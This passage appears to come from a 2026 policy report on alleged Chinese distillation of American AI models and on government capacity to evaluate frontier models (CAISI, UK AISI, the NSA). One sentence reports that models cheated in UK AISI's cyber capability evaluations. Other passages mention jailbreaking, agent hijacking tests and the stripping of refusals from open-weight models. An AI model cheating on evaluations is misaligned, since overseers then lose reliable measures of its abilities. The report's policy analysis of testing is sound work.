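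*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. The six companies did not immediately respond. According to The Korea Times, Beijing also said that many AI companies use distillation, and this claim is true. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

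Moonshot had already attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a more pointed reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian pointed out that Fable had been public for only about 15 days when K3 launched, and joked that training a new frontier model in that time would be a world record. This is a good argument against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a last round of training on Fable's answers, or the use of older Claude models, which the agencies also allege.

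Outsiders can look for traces of distillation in the model itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed how K3 described itself and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is evidence that the training data included Claude's writing. But the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, so K3 could have learned to call itself Claude without any distillation campaign by Moonshot. Comparing K3 with other models trained on similar web data would help distinguish the two explanations.

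Anthropic accused Moonshot of generating more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, that is about 7 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a pretraining set of 10 trillion. Distillation on that scale could hardly supply a model's general knowledge, but it could be very valuable in post-training, where a fairly small number of good worked examples can teach a model how to reason or use tools. It is therefore plausible that distillation is "core" to how these companies refine their models, but doubtful that it is core to how they build them.

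In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios said that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of the original models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If he and the agencies are right, and China depends on distillation, a secret Chinese model far ahead of the American frontier is unlikely because it would have no stronger model to learn from. The exceptions would be if China had stolen an unreleased American model or found a better training method of its own.

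### If access to American outputs ends

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, which had reportedly become a problem for DeepSeek. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these measures would have an effect sooner than the loss of rented computing, because they hamper the post-training behind intermediate releases. Losing that computing would do more harm to the large pretraining runs that flagship models need.

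The measured lag should therefore grow if access ends, but probably not all at once. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Chinese developers can also learn from other Chinese models whose makers have already distilled American ones.

The two American measures came so close together that it will be difficult to tell which caused any slowdown. Comparing the companies may help. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai and DeepSeek, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause. If all three slow down, and the slowdown affects their updates before their flagship models, distillation probably mattered more.

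American analysts would also lose information if a Chinese developer moved to a Chinese model on its own servers, because Anthropic would no longer receive the developer's requests. Records of such requests can show which skills a developer is working on months before it releases a model. Hamit reports that the requests Moonshot allegedly sent to Claude concentrated on coding, data analysis, reasoning, tool use and control of a computer.

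## Evaluation capacity in Washington, London and Beijing

CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release and published the results nine days later. How quickly and how well a government can assess a foreign model depends on its staff, computers, private tests and access to other models for comparison. Washington is short of money and people, London relies on American companies for most of the strongest comparison models, and Beijing has trouble getting the models it most wants to test.

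### What a testing centre needs

A detailed public estimate of the cost comes from Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report that CNAS published in November 2025. They proposed this annual budget for CAISI:

| Item | Staff | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber experts | 10 | 3.4 |
| Biology experts | 10 | 3.4 |
| Experts on Communist Party influence in models | 10 | 3.4 |
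| Experts on risks from foreign adversaries | 5 | 1.7 |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | 6.8 |
| Information security specialists | 10 | 3.4 |
| Leadership, liaison, legal and other staff | 35 | 12.0 |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | – | 20.0 |
| Computing | – | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | 59.2 |

The budget includes as many posts for studying political influence as for studying hacking, although a model's political slant is weak evidence of what it can do. The 20 general scientists and the cyber experts would presumably do most of the elicitation. Egan and colleagues assume a salary of $190,000, which is close to the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale but much less than AI companies can offer people with these skills.

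At $2 an hour per chip, five million dollars would rent about 285 chips for a year. Kimi K3 fills about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, so one copy needs at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and CAISI could keep at most eight copies running. That is enough to run benchmarks on one very large model at a time, but it would leave little computing for training the model further, which is how testers find out what a determined user could turn it into.

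A centre needs specialists as well as AI scientists. For example, CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biological questions were correct. Checking them would require biology specialists, some with security clearances, because the correct answer to a question about weapons may be secret.

### Money and staff

CAISI's actual budget is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 financial year and extended that funding in 2025. In July 2024 a federal fund for modernising government technology promised another $10 million, but agencies usually have to repay such money within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 per cent of it and repaid 20 per cent. Egan and colleagues could not tell which account the repayments came from. If NIST used the money Congress had set aside for CAISI, the repayments reduced CAISI's budget.

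Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of the loan. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million and says this is about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two funding ratios differ mainly because of the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. By Transformer's ratios, UK AISI has up to twice as much money per employee as CAISI.

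UK AISI seems to get more done than CAISI. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so this is weak evidence that its testers are worse. Transformer also says that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

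Congress has considered spending more. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI but, according to Transformer, had little chance of passing in that Congress. Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide $20 million, about a third of what CNAS proposed. It would also write CAISI's duties into law, which might matter more than the money, since no federal agency or AI company now has to act on what CAISI finds.

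### Borrowed experts and borrowed models

CAISI can't afford to hire all the experts it needs, but it can borrow some from elsewhere in government. It oversees the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group, which draws on the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) says the group is designed to respond quickly and will test models before release for risks involving cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. That refers to American models, but the same experts could examine a Chinese model once its weights were public.

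In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government models with few or no guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. These agreements also help CAISI assess foreign models, because a Chinese model's score is much more informative when compared with American scores that filters haven't lowered. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview depended on Anthropic's willingness to supply a version with its system-level safeguards switched off.

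All of this is voluntary, and the public knows little about the terms. The Commerce Department soon removed its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House told the department to remove it while officials were finishing an executive order on the same subject.

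London is more exposed because Washington can cut off its access to American models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in the summer the Trump administration made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Taken literally, such an order covers British government testers. UK AISI could still download Chinese models, but it would lose the best American ones to compare them with.

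### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber skills. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted on the design of the process but has no named role in decisions on individual models.

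Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as a compulsory licence. But Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that they may never learn its result because the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate".

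The order does not specify where a model must come from, so the NSA could run its classified tests on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. But Z.ai is unlikely to offer an American intelligence agency 30 days with an unreleased model, so the NSA would get the weights at the same time as everyone else.

The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking needs and which agencies should do the technical work. The White House met its August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish the framework. In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit. In November it declined to give the group key documents about the framework, according to The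 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA has tested any Chinese models this way.

### Who directs CAISI

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times reports that some officials resented this, because they thought the order had set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role.

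In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That can't be entirely right, because NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all published after the June instruction, and a later guide to handling incidents during training and testing. The halt may have applied only to reports on American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. In either case, the public would read about the flaws CAISI finds in Chinese models but not those it finds in American ones, which would be misleading even if every published score were accurate.

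The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches Executive Order 14434, which required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules unchanged, so the centre's new name is not evidence of new duties.

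The change in who directs the work matters more. On 12 October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November two former officials were telling reporters that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

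In July Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and he would now oversee people whose job includes testing Moonshot's models. A finding that Kimi owed little to American models would embarrass him. He wouldn't necessarily suppress it, but a testing body should not have to rely on his restraint.

Also in October, the President asked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Clayton leads a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Clayton is well placed to combine the intelligence agencies' work with the Commerce Department's. A CNAS commentator had complained that this rarely happens. For example, a test score for GLM-5.3 would be much more informative alongside an intelligence report on who in the Chinese military is using it. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice,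 a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments present model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Assessments in three days

Remler's *Red Lines* proposes much faster work. It would have the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaking and agent hijacking, according to the Chinese edition published by Huxiu, a technology news site. The recent assessments took longer:

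| Model | Days from announcement to publication | What CAISI had to test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31, of which testing took up to 22 | Downloaded weights |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | A hosted service |
| GLM-5.3 | 34, or 23 from the release of the weights | Downloaded weights |
| CNAS proposal | 3 | – |

Machines could do much of the work in time. Testers can run hundreds of attempts at once if they have enough chips, and even the six-hour limit that Z.ai used on one set of exploit tasks fits into 72 hours twelve times. Reading the results is slower. If a person needs 20 minutes for each transcript, the 410 attempts that Anthropic made with GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench would take

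410 × 20 / 60 ≈ 137 hours

That is three eight-hour days of work for nearly six people on one benchmark. Testers who skipped the reading would have to accept every success without checking for cheating, which UK AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Evaluators on a short deadline would also have less time to discover that they were running the model badly. A team with three days might well have missed the prompt from Z.ai that GLM-5.2 needed to do its best in mathematics. The hijacking attacks that CAISI's software developed separately for each model would probably be among the first tests dropped, although Remler particularly wants hijacking tested. The team would not be able to train the model further unless it was small.

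Setting the deadline from the day a company announces its model causes another problem, because the weights may not be available yet. Moonshot and Z.ai recently announced models 11 days before the release, or promised release, of their weights. A three-day assessment would have to use a hosted service, which would put CAISI's private test tasks at some risk. Counting from the release of the weights would avoid this, but CAISI would then publish nothing during the days when public interest is greatest.

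Speed does have one strong argument in its favour, which is the number of models. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. If each released a major model every six months, as Moonshot usually does, CAISI would have 14 to assess each year:

14 × 22 days = 308 days

14 × 3 days = 42 days

A single team working at the pace of the GLM-5.2 assessment would be busy for most of the year and have almost no time to build new tests. Z.ai alone released GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 between June and November.

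The best use of the first 72 hours is probably to report the capabilities a model has shown, without drawing conclusions about what it can't do. If GLM-5.3 writes a working browser exploit on its second day in the laboratory, defenders should hear about it immediately, because further testing won't change that finding. If it writes none in three days, that is only weak evidence that it can't. CAISI could publish the successes in a short warning and save its estimates of the lag, the refusal rates and any claims of inability for a full report a month later.

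### American models seen from Beijing

Chinese testers have less access to American models than CAISI has to Chinese ones. Most of the Chinese models that worry Washington are free to download, but the American models that presumably worry Beijing are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer them in China. Bodies that might try to assess them include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that runs an AI risk monitor. China also has a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees as a way for foreigners to engage with China on AI safety and learn how its approach to frontier AI is changing.

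Testers in China can fully examine American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and remove their refusals. These tests give only a low minimum estimate of American ability, because the strongest American models are closed. By contrast, CAISI's tests of downloaded models have covered the best models that Chinese companies had released.

For closed models, a Chinese institute could buy access through the same resellers that American agencies say Chinese developers use. It would get the public version, with its filters on. Suppose a model can solve 57 per cent of a set of exploit tasks, roughly the score CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and a filter blocks four-fifths of the tasks at random. The testers would record a score of

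0.57 × 0.2 ≈ 11 per cent

That is about half of what GLM-5.2 scored. A careful tester would exclude the blocked requests, but filters are more likely to stop the most dangerous tasks, so the remaining tasks would not be a fair sample. The American company would also see every prompt, so a Chinese ministry that tested Claude on its own military problems would be revealing them to Anthropic, and possibly to the American government.

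Chinese officials cannot test some models at all. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, and the suspension for foreign nationals showed that Washington can cut off access to other models without warning. In these cases, Chinese officials have to rely on spies, the companies' own claims, or test results that Western governments publish.

The published results may be the most useful of these. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, which no Chinese institute could obtain by using the public services. Chinese officials can use these scores to see how far ahead the American models are. A government that can't measure its rival's models has reason to assume the worst about them. The scores might reassure or alarm Chinese officials, but they should at least make their estimates more accurate.

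Talks between the United States and China could help a little. Egan and colleagues recommended that officials, academics and companies from both countries meet to discuss how to respond to AI accidents, and compared this with a nuclear convention that Washington and Moscow both joined after the Chernobyl disaster. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI. Agreeing on how to report an accident is much easier than letting the other side test an unreleased model. Neither government would learn much about the other's best models from such an agreement, but their testers might get used to talking to each other.

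### Public reports or classified ones

The executive order revived an argument about who should test models. CAISI's 2025 instructions had divided the work sensibly on paper. They put CAISI in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and told it to work with the intelligence agencies on methods, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The order moved decisions about the most dangerous cyber skills to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian one, a point that *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses.

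There are good reasons to give the NSA a large part in testing. It can build tasks from intelligence on what foreign hackers attempt. CAISI cannot publish that intelligence and may not be allowed to see it. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and prevents hostile developers from learning what American testers failed to find. A public report naming the best open-weight model for hacking would also help criminals choose what to download, although they could learn nearly as much from the developer's own announcement.

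One argument for publishing assessments is that they reach the people who need the warning. A hospital or a small bank has no one cleared to read an NSA assessment, but it has to repair its systems before attackers use the new model. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, readers of CAISI's report on V4 Pro could work out that the model's measured lag depended on how the benchmarks were weighted. They could not have done so from a classified summary that said only that the model was eight months behind.

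Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* similarly criticizes the use of a secret benchmark whose results a single official interprets. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, is less critical and calls for a balance between transparency, congressional oversight and national security. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating the work would create a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data that would be an attractive target for hackers.

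Evaluations also need to be credible to foreign readers. The introduction to Huxiu's edition of *Red Lines* calls the work a product of confrontational thinking and says the security threats it describes serve to lobby for suppressing China. American officials make this charge easier to believe when they mix measurement with strategy. In an August 2026 article for CNAS, Remler argued for gathering better evidence on Chinese models and, in the same passage, for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". A testing centre attached to such a campaign would have trouble persuading a neutral government that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, unless it published enough for that government to repeat the test.

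Open weights weaken the argument for secrecy. Beijing already has GLM-5.3, so it learns little about the model from an American score. Information about the test tasks, the unrestricted American models, and how Chinese officials and soldiers use Chinese models is more sensitive. Washington could keep that information secret and still publish the Chinese models' scores, the methods and the number of attempts. But without the American models' scores, the public couldn't check CAISI's estimate of how many months the Chinese models lag behind, so CAISI would have to either publish those scores or ask the public to trust its estimate.

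Britain's experience suggests that a civilian institute can work closely with intelligence agencies and still publish. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and, according to Transformer, appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director in September 2025. It has published its cyber results for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro but kept its earlier comparisons internal. In August, five Democratic senators sought a similar balance when they asked the administration to explain publicly how it decides to limit access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary.
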